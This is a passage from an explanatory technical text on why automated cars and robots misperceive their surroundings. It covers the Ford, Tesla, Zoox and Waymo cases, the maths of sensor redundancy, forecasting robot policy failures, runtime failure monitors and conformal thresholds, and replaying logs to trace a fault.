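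Fixed objects are also far more common than stopped cars on a motorway. If a car passes 1,000 signs and bridges for every stopped vehicle in its lane, and its radar mistakes 1% of those signs and bridges for obstacles, it will give ten false alarms for every stopped vehicle. Braking hard for no reason can cause a crash with the car behind, so engineers have often made their systems discount stationary radar returns. This approach assumes that an object that has never moved is probably not a vehicle in the lane.

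Ford's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down for traffic ahead, has a rule of this kind. At high speed it does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. The rule can exclude a car that stopped before it came within the sensors' range, but not one that brakes to a stop within that range. The threshold is 65 mph in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) and 62 mph in *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Both agencies give false detections as Ford's reason for the rule.

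Both investigated two fatal crashes in early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which combines this cruise control with automatic steering and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in its lane, killing the driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at about 72 mph hit one of two stopped cars and pushed it into the other, killing two people. Both Fords were travelling above the threshold, so the cruise control would not have slowed them even if it had detected the stopped cars. NHTSA found four more collisions in which a Ford with automatic steering hit something stopped or slow in its lane, two of them involving BlueCruise vehicles.

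The Fords also had automatic emergency braking, a separate function that stays active for stationary vehicles at high speed, but it did not brake in either crash. To brake, it required high confidence from the combined radar and camera data. In Philadelphia, the combined system first registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with low confidence, while the camera system registered no threat. The NTSB thinks the detection most likely came from radar.

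By then, the confidence requirement made little difference, because full braking at about 10 m/s² for 0.4 seconds would have reduced the speed by only about 9 mph. The emergency system therefore failed mainly at perception, whereas the cruise control's speed threshold was a planning rule that Ford wrote to compensate for weak perception.

Driver behavior also contributed to both crashes. The San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's touchscreen. In Philadelphia, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond, partly due to alcohol, as the probable cause. She was also driving 27 mph above the limit, and the cruise control's rule would not have applied at a legal speed.

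A stopped vehicle can also be hard to detect at low speed, especially when another vehicle has been hiding it. In 2018, a Tesla on a motorway in Culver City, California, was following a vehicle that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla's cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated from 21 mph towards its set speed of 80 mph. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reports that the system detected a stationary object only 0.49 seconds before the car hit the truck at 31 mph. Tesla's emergency braking needed matching detections from the radar and the camera, and it did not activate. The crash does not show that a speed rule like Ford's was involved.

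A US standard that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 will require them to avoid stopped vehicles at speeds of up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least begin braking at speeds of up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking 146 feet (45 m) away. A study the NTSB cites puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end impact at about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

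### Robotaxi recalls in 2026

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid the scene of a fire. Firefighters had not marked off the area with cones. The vehicle drove in, then braked hard and tried to steer away before stopping. A remote operator guided it out. A week before Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, issued a recall over the problem, the top US vehicle safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

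Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles in July. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This wording suggests a perception failure, but "respond" could also cover planning, and the field for the cause is blank. The vehicle braked late, so it did eventually register some hazard. The update improved an existing ability to handle smoke, so Zoox's engineers had anticipated smoke but not dealt with it well enough. Zoox found no other event of this kind.

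Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after two groups of events. On April 11 and 19, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing motorway ramps and into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo stopped or restricted motorway driving after each group and decided on June 8 to recall the vehicles.

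In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the Phoenix events to cars that did not recognise the closure signs, which is a perception failure. It attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Giving too much priority to other hazards would be a planning failure, because a car could recognise the cones and still drive between them to avoid something its software ranked as more dangerous. The update improved both recognition and priorities, so it doesn't show which had failed. It also makes cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, so they can respond before confirming it.

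### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system relies entirely on cameras to steer, accelerate and brake under a driver's supervision. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, that happened while FSD was in use and something impaired the cameras' view. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In its later *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency lists glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of conditions that impair the view. It largely excludes ordinary rain and darkness, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

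Fog and dust make objects harder to see by reducing contrast, the difference in brightness between an object and its background. In a standard model, contrast falls exponentially with distance:

contrast at distance d = original contrast × e^(−b × d)

Here b measures how thick the fog is. If a black object against the horizon has an original contrast of 1, and its contrast falls to 0.05 at 100 m, then b is about 0.03 per metre. In the same fog, a pale trailer against a bright sky might have an original contrast of only 0.1, which would fall to 0.05 at 23 m. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers that distance in just over a second. A network may need more or less contrast than 0.05 to detect an object, but in this model the pale object always disappears first.

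According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A separate function is meant to detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either did not detect the impairment or alerted the driver only immediately before impact, so drivers may not have known that they needed to take over.

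Tesla began developing an update to the warning function in June 2024. Its analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also says that a method called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the problem of glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla which cars have it and requested the test results. The agency has not yet determined whether FSD has a safety defect.

### The camera-only and multi-sensor positions

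Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that conflicting data from different sensors creates ambiguity, which is riskier than relying on one type of sensor. The Chinese motoring column 试驾备忘录 (2026) summarises this argument in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an article labelled as AI-generated. The article adds that Tesla developed a more precise radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it because it added more noise than useful information. On this view, more driving data and better software can make up for having only cameras.

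The same article says that most large Chinese carmakers take the opposing position and add lidar to give the car another source of information when cameras perform badly. An expert at a lidar maker argues that unusual conditions are rare across the industry but put the drivers who meet them in real danger.

The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, citing the US site Electrek, reports in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) that Musk acknowledged in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone. At the time, he maintained that no suitable radar was available. NHTSA has also asked for material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of cameras. The document's title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

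Musk is right that sensors sometimes disagree and that engineers then need a rule for choosing between them. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one real obstacle in 1,000 and each give a false alarm in one clear scene in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
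| Brake only if both detect an obstacle | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Brake if either detects an obstacle | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |

Adding a radar can therefore double the number of missed obstacles if the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, as the Culver City Tesla's emergency braking did. Removing the radar is one way to deal with conflicts between the sensors. Another is to warn the driver or slow down gently when only one sensor detects an obstacle, and brake hard when both do. Waymo's update uses a similar graded response for possible construction zones.

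### How much a second sensor helps

The case for redundancy rests on multiplication. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail in 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one case in a million. Now suppose that some share β of each sensor's failures has a cause that disables both sensors at once. If p is the failure rate of each sensor, then

rate at which both fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

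The first term covers failures from shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p at 1/1,000 and β at 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is 0.9 in a million. The sensors fail together about 51 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both sensors fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
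| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | About 1 in 5,000 |

Two sensors are 20 times as reliable as one when 5% of failures have a common cause. A third sensor vulnerable to the same causes would hardly help, because those causes would still disable all three in 50 of every million cases. Reducing the share of failures with a common cause from 5% to 1% would help much more.

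A shared condition can also make two sensors fail together, even if it doesn't disable both every time. Suppose one scene in 5,000 contains heavy smoke, which gives each sensor a 50% chance of failing. Even if the sensors fail independently in smoke, both fail in a quarter of the smoky scenes. That is one scene in 20,000 overall, a rate that tests in clear air would not reveal.

Smoke could realistically make cameras and lidar fail together, because it scatters both visible light and the infrared light that lidars use. Radar waves are thousands of times longer and pass through smoke with little loss, so radar is a better backup in smoke. Fog and dust have similar effects. Glare mainly affects cameras, so both radar and lidar can help. However, detecting solid objects through smoke may not be enough for a robotaxi to recognise the scene of a fire. Zoox's vehicles carry radar and lidar as well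 as cameras, and in its filing Zoox doesn't attribute the June event to any particular sensor.

Dirt can also degrade several sensors at once. Spray from a wet road can cover both a camera and a nearby lidar, and thick mud or ice can weaken radar too. Mounting the sensors farther apart and cleaning them separately makes this less likely, although a very dirty road can still affect them all.

Shared software can cancel the benefit of extra sensors. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the woman in time, but the same tracking rule discarded the history of their detections whenever her label changed. Another lidar would not have helped if its data had gone through that rule too. Tracking can also fail at very low speed. In May 2025, Zoox filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* with NHTSA about software that could lose track of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user right next to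 the vehicle.

The Tempe car did have a more independent backup, an emergency braking system from Volvo that used its own sensors and rules. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement, and the system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real benefit would probably have been smaller.

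Uber's software switched off Volvo's system whenever Uber's was driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misinterpreted each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from both. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority, which allowed both systems to run at the same time.

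## Predicting a failure before it does harm

Uber's cars had travelled the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, but those trips did not lead anyone to correct the tracking rule. Predicting a failure can mean any of three things:

- finding the conditions that will cause it, such as a pedestrian whose label keeps changing
- estimating how often a robot will fail in a new setting, such as a warehouse with different lighting
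- recognising that a robot is about to fail now, in time to stop it.

Engineers may be able to predict one aspect of failure but not others. They may know that dust blocks a camera's view without knowing how often the robot will meet dust, or measure a failure rate of 5% without being able to tell which attempts will fail.

### Whether engineered perception fails more predictably

The argument that engineered perception fails more predictably than learned perception has three premises: engineers have written down the system's assumptions, they can list the conditions that violate those assumptions, and they can calculate the resulting error.

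The premise about calculation is strong. An engineer can work out on paper that a formula assuming a height of 1.7 m will place a 1.1 m child 55% too far away. Gates and filters make the calculation harder, because a small difference in conditions can completely change the outcome, but an engineer can still simulate the rules step by step. ESA reproduced Schiaparelli's error with such a simulation.

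The assumptions behind hand-engineered perception are mostly written down, but some are hard to recognize. The gate in ispace's first lander depended on the ground not dropping by 3 km at once, but this assumption was expressed as a threshold in the program, which is hard to recognize as a statement about craters.

Predicting a failure depends on engineers listing in advance the circumstances a robot will meet, and they can miss some. ispace's simulations did not adequately represent the terrain near the crater, and Schiaparelli's engineers underestimated how long a sensor's signal would last. Ingenuity flew long enough to leave the flat, pebbly ground its engineers had planned for.

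Learned perception has the same problem. Sinha and colleagues argue that designers generally can't identify every aspect of the environment that affects a learned component, and that provable safety guarantees are therefore almost impossible without restrictive assumptions.

Engineers can calculate how wrong a hand-engineered formula will be only if they know by how much its assumptions fail. Even with that knowledge, they usually have to run a learned network and measure its error.

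### Listing triggering conditions

Car makers have a standard for compiling such lists, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera faces a low sun. The standard's term for a circumstance that sets off such a hazard is "triggering condition". For the ground formula, the list would include hard braking, heavy luggage and hills.

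Engineers judge whether the risk from each triggering condition is acceptable. If it isn't, they improve the system or restrict where people may use it. The standard also distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones, which allows for gaps in the engineers' initial list. Engineers look for the unknown scenarios largely through broad testing, such as long drives on public roads and randomised simulations.

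Broad testing finds rare conditions slowly. If a car completes n similar, independent trips without a certain kind of crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n per trip, with 95% confidence. After 50,000 such trips, the rate could still be as high as one crash in about 17,000 trips, and a company with thousands of cars could make 17,000 trips within days.

### Changing one factor at a time

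Researchers can use a stress test to search directly for the conditions that trigger a network's failures. They change one factor, such as the lighting, keep everything else the same and measure how much performance falls. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on two policies trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations to grasp objects. Each policy succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions.

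The twelve changes were three colours of lighting, three colours of table background, four extra objects, a person close to the table and a different table height. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference. Few people would have predicted this by imagining themselves in the robot's place, especially since the demonstrations included objects in many positions.

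If a robot uses a formula to locate objects on a table, an engineer can calculate the error that a change in the table's height would cause. Suppose a camera looks straight down from 1 m above the table, and someone raises the table by 5 cm. If the formula still uses the old height, it places an object that is 30 cm from the centre of the camera's view at 30 / 0.95, or 31.6 cm. The gripper would aim 1.6 cm too far out and 5 cm too low.

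Changing one factor at a time keeps the number of tests manageable, but it can miss harmful combinations. Twelve factors, each present or absent, have 4,096 combinations, and testing each combination 20 times would take about 82,000 trials per policy. Mallak and Maalouf's driving tests showed that adding up the effects of single changes doesn't solve this problem.

### Forecasting success without running the robot

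Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 trials on a real robot, but only to check a method meant to make most such trials unnecessary. It forecasts a policy's success rate under a given change as follows:

1. Take 100 camera images from the start of ordinary attempts. Have an image generator edit each one to show the change, such as a person near the table. A vision-language model compares four edited versions with the original and picks the best, or rejects them all.
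2. Feed each edited image to the policy and record the network's internal activity as a list of numbers. Measure how far these numbers are from those for the most similar training images.
3. Set a threshold using ordinary images. The policy fails in about 35% of ordinary attempts, so choose the distance that 35% of ordinary images exceed.
4. Count the edited images that exceed the threshold. If 80 out of 100 do, forecast a success rate of 20%.

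The method uses the share of unusual images as its estimate of the failure rate. The two may not rise together, so the forecasts need checking against real trials. On average, the forecasts differed from the measured success rates by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Part of this difference is measurement noise, because a success rate of 65% measured over 20 attempts has a standard error of about 11 points.

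The forecasts also put the changes in roughly the right order of difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. This can help engineers decide what data to collect. For one policy, Majumdar and colleagues recorded about 100 new demonstrations for each of the three changes with the worst forecasts. After further training, the policy's success rate under those changes was two to seven times as high as before. It also improved under other colours of lighting and background, for which they had collected no new data.

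This method can't forecast the effect of changes that don't appear in the image, such as a heavier object that looks the same. The edits also left shadows unchanged when the lighting changed, and they gave added objects inconsistent shapes across the robot's two camera views. Better editing might not make the forecasts much more accurate, however. With real images of the changed scenes, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, although these forecasts used only about a fifth as many images.

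A single image from the start of an attempt also can't show what happens after the robot moves. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) simulated whole attempts with a video-generation model. The policy chose a movement, the video model generated what the robot's four cameras would show next, and the policy used those images to choose its next movement. People then judged whether each eight-second simulated attempt had succeeded.

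The team checked its forecasts with more than 1,600 real trials. For its best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. The videos also suggested that many failures with unfamiliar targets happened because the policy reached for a more familiar object instead. When told to pick up a pink brush, for example, it reached for a banana.

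However, the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones. The video model had trouble simulating contact between objects, especially small ones, and in one video a new object appeared without any cause. A simulator with this bias can still be useful for comparing policies. If it forecasts success rates of 20%, 30% and 40% for three policies that really achieve 50%, 60% and 70%, it ranks them correctly, and the correlation between forecast and real rates is 1. But a hospital that needs a success rate of at least 60% would reject all three based on these forecasts, even though two meet the requirement.

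The same caution applies to *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026), which reports a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real results. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that such agreement depends on which policies the researchers tested. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video.

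Simulation can also add to the list of triggering conditions. The Gemini Robotics Team generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. In one, someone told the robot to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team reproduced both behaviours on a real robot, using props. This is much safer than waiting for an accident, but people still have to decide what kinds of hazard to generate.

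### What a runtime monitor can measure

A runtime monitor watches a running system and warns when it may be failing. The gate in a navigation filter is an engineered example. Monitors for learned systems often use novelty, disagreement or a classifier trained on the network's internal activity.

A novelty score measures how much an input differs from the training data, often by comparing the network's internal activity on that input with its activity on training images, as in the forecasting method.

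Engineers can train several networks for the same task from different random starting values and measure how much their estimates disagree. If five networks place a car 19 to 21 m away, the estimate is probably sound, but if their estimates range from 12 to 35 m, at least some must be wrong. Networks that learned the same shortcut, however, can agree on a wrong answer. All 11 depth models in *What the Averages Hide* underestimated the distance to the printed boards, typically by about a factor of two, so comparing them would have revealed little of the error. Mahato and Ren (2026) note in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* that uncertainty estimates can also become less reliable when the data change.

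Running several large networks takes a lot of compute, so some monitors draw several possible actions from one policy and measure how much they vary. A third option is to record many successful and failed attempts and train a classifier, a kind of probe, to distinguish them by the policy's internal activity.

*SAFE* (2025) compares these signals for three VLAs in simulation. The table shows AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

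| Signal | Tasks used to train the monitor | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from past successes, minus distance from past failures | 81% | 74% |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 71% | 71% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 81% | 78% |

The classifier has an advantage only on new tasks, and it isn't large. The classifier adds less than a millisecond to each decision, whereas sampling ten actions made one of the policies take 2.2 times as long. But it needs recorded failures, which can be hard to collect on a real robot. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids the need for them by combining a novelty score with a check for inconsistency between overlapping plans.

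A high AUROC may also include warnings that come too late, since a monitor can easily recognise a failing attempt once the robot has dropped the cup. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore trained a classifier only on the part of each failed attempt before the mistake, and counted a detection only if it came no later than the mistake. Their score was the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, so an alarm unrelated to failure would score roughly 20%. On a real robot, their monitor scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones.

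### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful errors

Novelty alone is a poor predictor of harm because many unfamiliar things don't matter to the robot's task. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar kind and a nearby tree. The drone is unlikely to hit the bird but could hit the tree, yet a novelty score might be higher for the bird. They argue that a monitor should instead estimate how a perception error will affect the whole robot, given its speed, route and other sensors.

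How long a failure lasts also matters. One missed detection may be harmless if the drone detects the tree in the next image, but darkness can make its vision fail in image after image. Averages over separate images don't show how long such a run of errors will last.

Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) measured how often unfamiliar inputs lead to failure in *VLA-Scope*. They ran OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, 1,400 times in simulated scenes, each with one of seven kinds of change. It succeeded in 751 of those runs, so an alarm that predicted failure whenever it detected a change would have been wrong more than half the time, even if it detected every change. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% when the layout of objects changed to 77.5% when the camera moved.

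Zhu and colleagues first use a classifier to decide, from the first image and the instruction, whether the situation is unfamiliar and what kind of change has occurred. If the situation is unfamiliar, a second classifier combines this information with the robot's movements and the policy's internal activity to estimate the risk of failure. Its AUROC rose from 0.69 after 10 actions to 0.85 after 60, because the robot's behaviour, such as repeated small corrections, provides evidence that isn't in the first image.

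The first step also causes the system to miss failures. It classified 216 of the changed scenes as familiar, and the robot failed in 45 of them. The two-step design would not have given any of those 45 failures a risk score.

### Conformal thresholds and when their guarantee lapses

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past runs to set how high a monitor's score must be to trigger a warning. In a simple version, engineers record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and use the 95th smallest of these values as the threshold.

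If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps below, between and above the sorted values. Five of those gaps are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. *SAFE* uses a more complex version, in which the threshold changes during a run.

Even a monitor that produced random scores would meet this guarantee's 5% target, but it would miss about 95% of failures. The guarantee requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. A new building, camera or task can break this condition.

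Suppose the threshold is 0.7, and dim lighting adds 0.2 to every score. Every run that would have peaked above 0.5 now causes a false alarm. If 30 of the 99 recorded runs peaked above 0.5, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 30%. If dim lighting lowered the scores instead, the monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures, and an operator might take the lack of alarms as a sign of safety. A conformal threshold is therefore a design assumption of the monitor and, like the assumed height of a pedestrian, can become wrong without any sign.

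Podolinsky and colleagues tested a standard conformal threshold in 14 experiments with different divisions of the data. Depending on the false-alarm target, the threshold met it in 57–71% of experiments on familiar tasks and at most 21% on new ones. The shortfall on familiar tasks is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee applies to the average over many possible sets of recorded runs, and any single set can give a threshold that is too low. The drop on new tasks is expected when exchangeability fails.

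Their alternative limits both false alarms and missed failures, and gives no threshold when the recorded runs can't support both limits. When it gave a threshold, both limits held in every experiment on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40–86% of experiments. This comparison favours the alternative somewhat, because it excludes the 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments where the alternative gave no threshold, which may have been the hardest.

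*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to make the recorded runs more like those the robot will encounter. The added runs were used both to train the monitor and to set its threshold. On a real arm, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of failures detected, from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. But more than half of the first policy's runs failed, so a rule that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73 for that policy, well above the improved monitor's 0.54. Someone must also think of the changes before adding such runs, so the method still depends on the recorded runs resembling those the robot will encounter.

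### Early warnings inside OpenVLA

In June 2026, Mahato and Ren tested whether OpenVLA's internal activity changes shortly before it fails. They ran it on five simulated tasks, 20 times each, under every condition. The conditions differed only in the image that the policy received:

- The original image was unchanged.
- Occlusion covered part of the image with a black rectangle.
- Camera jitter shifted the image and filled the exposed edge with black.
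- Colour shift rescaled the red, green and blue values.

OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 runs with the original images and in 17 of 100 with occlusion. It never failed with the colour shift, which is odd given its 43 failures with the original images. Mahato and Ren could not test failure detection under that shift because there were no failures to detect.

Training a monitor to give early warnings requires a time for each failure. Mahato and Ren used a program that logged the first moment when the robot gripped the wrong object, dropped an object or made almost no progress towards the target for 25 steps. If none of these happened, the program logged the end of the run. They labelled the steps shortly before the logged time as the warning window, which was 20 steps long for training and 15 for testing, a mismatch they acknowledge. Nobody checked the program's labels by hand, and a run may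 have been beyond recovery long before the logged time.

They trained two simple monitors on the occluded runs. The first, a logistic probe, uses a weighted sum of internal values to separate steps in the warning window from earlier ones. The second, a mean-difference monitor, measures how far the internal activity lies along the line from the average successful run to the average failed one. For comparison, they measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied when they slightly altered the image.

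The table covers only steps from failed runs. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a step in the warning window scores higher than a step outside it. Average precision is roughly the share of warnings that are right, averaged over thresholds.

| Monitor | Shift | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe, layer 8 | Occlusion | 0.952 | 0.229 |
| Logistic probe, layer 10 | Occlusion | 0.801 | 0.092 |
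| Logistic probe, layer 16 | Occlusion | 0.972 | 0.352 |
| Mean difference, layer 16 | Occlusion | 0.654 | 0.057 |
| Variation in actions | Occlusion | 0.496 | Not reported |
| Logistic probe, layer 16 | Camera jitter | 0.689 | 0.062 |
| Mean difference, layer 16 | Camera jitter | 0.635 | 0.051 |

The probe's score of 0.972 may partly reflect its recognition of particular scenes, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren therefore describe the result as separating steps in hindsight, not as predicting failures in new runs. They also tested only three of the network's 32 layers.

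The camera jitter result is more informative about whether the probe learned something general, because the probe was not retrained for that shift. Its score fell to 0.689 but stayed above chance, so it can't have been responding only to the black rectangle. It might still respond to poor image quality or to how far the task has progressed. Even if the activity the probe reads does indicate coming failure, OpenVLA may not use that information to choose its actions.

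Mahato and Ren turned scores into warnings by setting a threshold that 5% of steps with the original images exceeded. A warning began after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted three steps, followed by a five-step pause. The layer 16 probe still averaged 3.32 warnings per run, and the other monitors averaged up to 6.05. Some of these warnings may have been right, since OpenVLA often fails with the original images too. But a false-alarm rate of 5% per step leads to many warnings in a long run. The reported figures imply about 380 steps per run, so about 19 would exceed the threshold.

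### How often a warning is right

Suppose 1% of the moments in a robot's operation come shortly before a failure, and a monitor detects 90% of those moments but gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. In 10,000 moments, 100 come shortly before a failure, and the monitor detects 90 of them. It also gives false alarms in 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 warnings, or about 15%, are correct.

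Podolinsky and colleagues use the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

share of warnings that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the share of moments that precede a failure, TPR is the share of those moments that the monitor detects, and FPR is the share of all other moments that trigger a false alarm. The same formula works if we count whole runs instead of moments. TPR is 90% throughout the table.

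| Moments that precede a failure | False-alarm rate | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.9% | About 50% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1.8% |

A monitor's warnings become less trustworthy as the robot becomes more reliable, even if the monitor stays the same. Tests with many failures can make a monitor look much more useful than it would be on a robot that rarely fails.

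Checking the risk score repeatedly causes more false alarms. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, 12.5% of the successful runs had a score above the warning threshold at step 60, but 51% had exceeded it at least once by then. A robot that stopped at the first warning would have interrupted about half of the runs that were going to succeed.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the robot does after a warning. Six or seven warnings for each real danger may be acceptable if the robot slows down for a second, but not if it brakes hard on a motorway. Uber's braking delay and Ford's rule about stationary vehicles were both meant to prevent false alarms, but they made real obstacles more dangerous.

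A robot's response to a warning can also do harm when the warning is right. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot always has to do something, even when its perception is unreliable. A drone whose vision has become unreliable might land at once, but it would need another way to check that it isn't landing on a busy road.

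## Explaining a failure after it has happened

A monitor can warn that a robot is about to fail without identifying the cause. After a failure, engineers need an explanation they can use to identify the cause, determine what change would have prevented the error, and predict errors nobody has observed yet.

In the earlier example, software placed a child at 31 m instead of 20 m. One possible explanation is that it assumes everyone is 1.7 m tall. If so, entering the child's true height should give 20 m, and the software should place a 1.3 m child who is 20 m away at 26 m. Engineers can check both predictions, which makes this a better explanation than saying that the software misjudged the distance, which only restates the error.

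Often any of several changes would have prevented the same accident. According to Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks on ExoMars descent craft*, the Schiaparelli inquiry listed four root causes: weak modelling of the parachute, poor handling of the overloaded rotation sensor, too little protection against faults, and mistakes in managing subcontractors and accepting hardware. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports that investigators also believed the craft could have landed despite mishandling the sensor data if it had had other checks. People choose which of these factors to call "the cause" partly based on what they can fix.

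### Tracing a fault through a log

For an engineered system, investigators can rerun the software on the data it received. PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots for drones, include tools for this, which PX4's *System-wide Replay* and ArduPilot's *Testing with Replay* describe. An investigation might go as follows:

1. Collect the log of everything the software received, at the full rate and with timestamps.
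2. Run the same software on the log and check that it produces the same estimates as it did in flight.
3. Compare each sensor reading with the filter's prediction. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* calls the difference the innovation. Find the first moment when it becomes unusually large.
4. Work out which assumption was false at that moment.
5. Change only the rule or number that contains the assumption, and run the log again.

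In an invented example, a drone flies 8 m above a flat roof, crosses the edge, continues over a street 12 m below the roof and then descends. Its gate rejects any height reading more than 5 m from the prediction.

| Time | Predicted height | Measured height | Innovation | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 s | 8.0 m | 8.1 m | 0.1 m | Accepts |
| 10.1 s | 8.0 m | 20.0 m | 12.0 m | Rejects |
| 30.0 s | 0.0 m | 12.1 m | 12.1 m | Rejects |

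At 30 seconds the software calculated that the drone had landed and stopped the motors, though the drone was still 12 m above the street. Its height estimate had first diverged from the height sensor's readings 20 seconds earlier. The accelerometers recorded no sudden climb at that moment, so either the ground had dropped or the sensor had failed. The sensor's later readings fell steadily as the drone descended, which suggests that it was working. The false assumption was that the ground never drops by more than 5 m between readings. If investigators widen the gate to 15 m and replay the log, the filter accepts the reading at 10.1 seconds and corrects its height. ispace's first lander failed in much the same way at the rim of a crater.

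A replay can't show what the drone would have done with a corrected height, because it uses readings from the original flight. The drone would have flown differently and recorded different readings. To find out whether it would have landed safely, investigators need a simulation that also models the drone's movement.

Comparing a robot's commanded movements with its actual movements can distinguish mechanical faults from software faults. ArduPilot's *Diagnosing some common problems using Logs* gives the example of a drone that suddenly rolls over. If the autopilot was commanding level flight, a motor or propeller has probably failed. If the autopilot commanded the roll and the drone followed the command, the fault is in the software or the estimates it used.

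### Where tracing stalls

The method depends on the log. ArduPilot can replay a flight only if someone switched on the right kind of logging beforehand. According to PX4's documentation, gaps in a log harm the replay, and PX4 can't replay a flight that ran several copies of its navigation filter. Schiaparelli transmitted data to its mothership during the descent, which ESA considers crucial to the investigation. For Ingenuity's last flight, the available data fit several scenarios.

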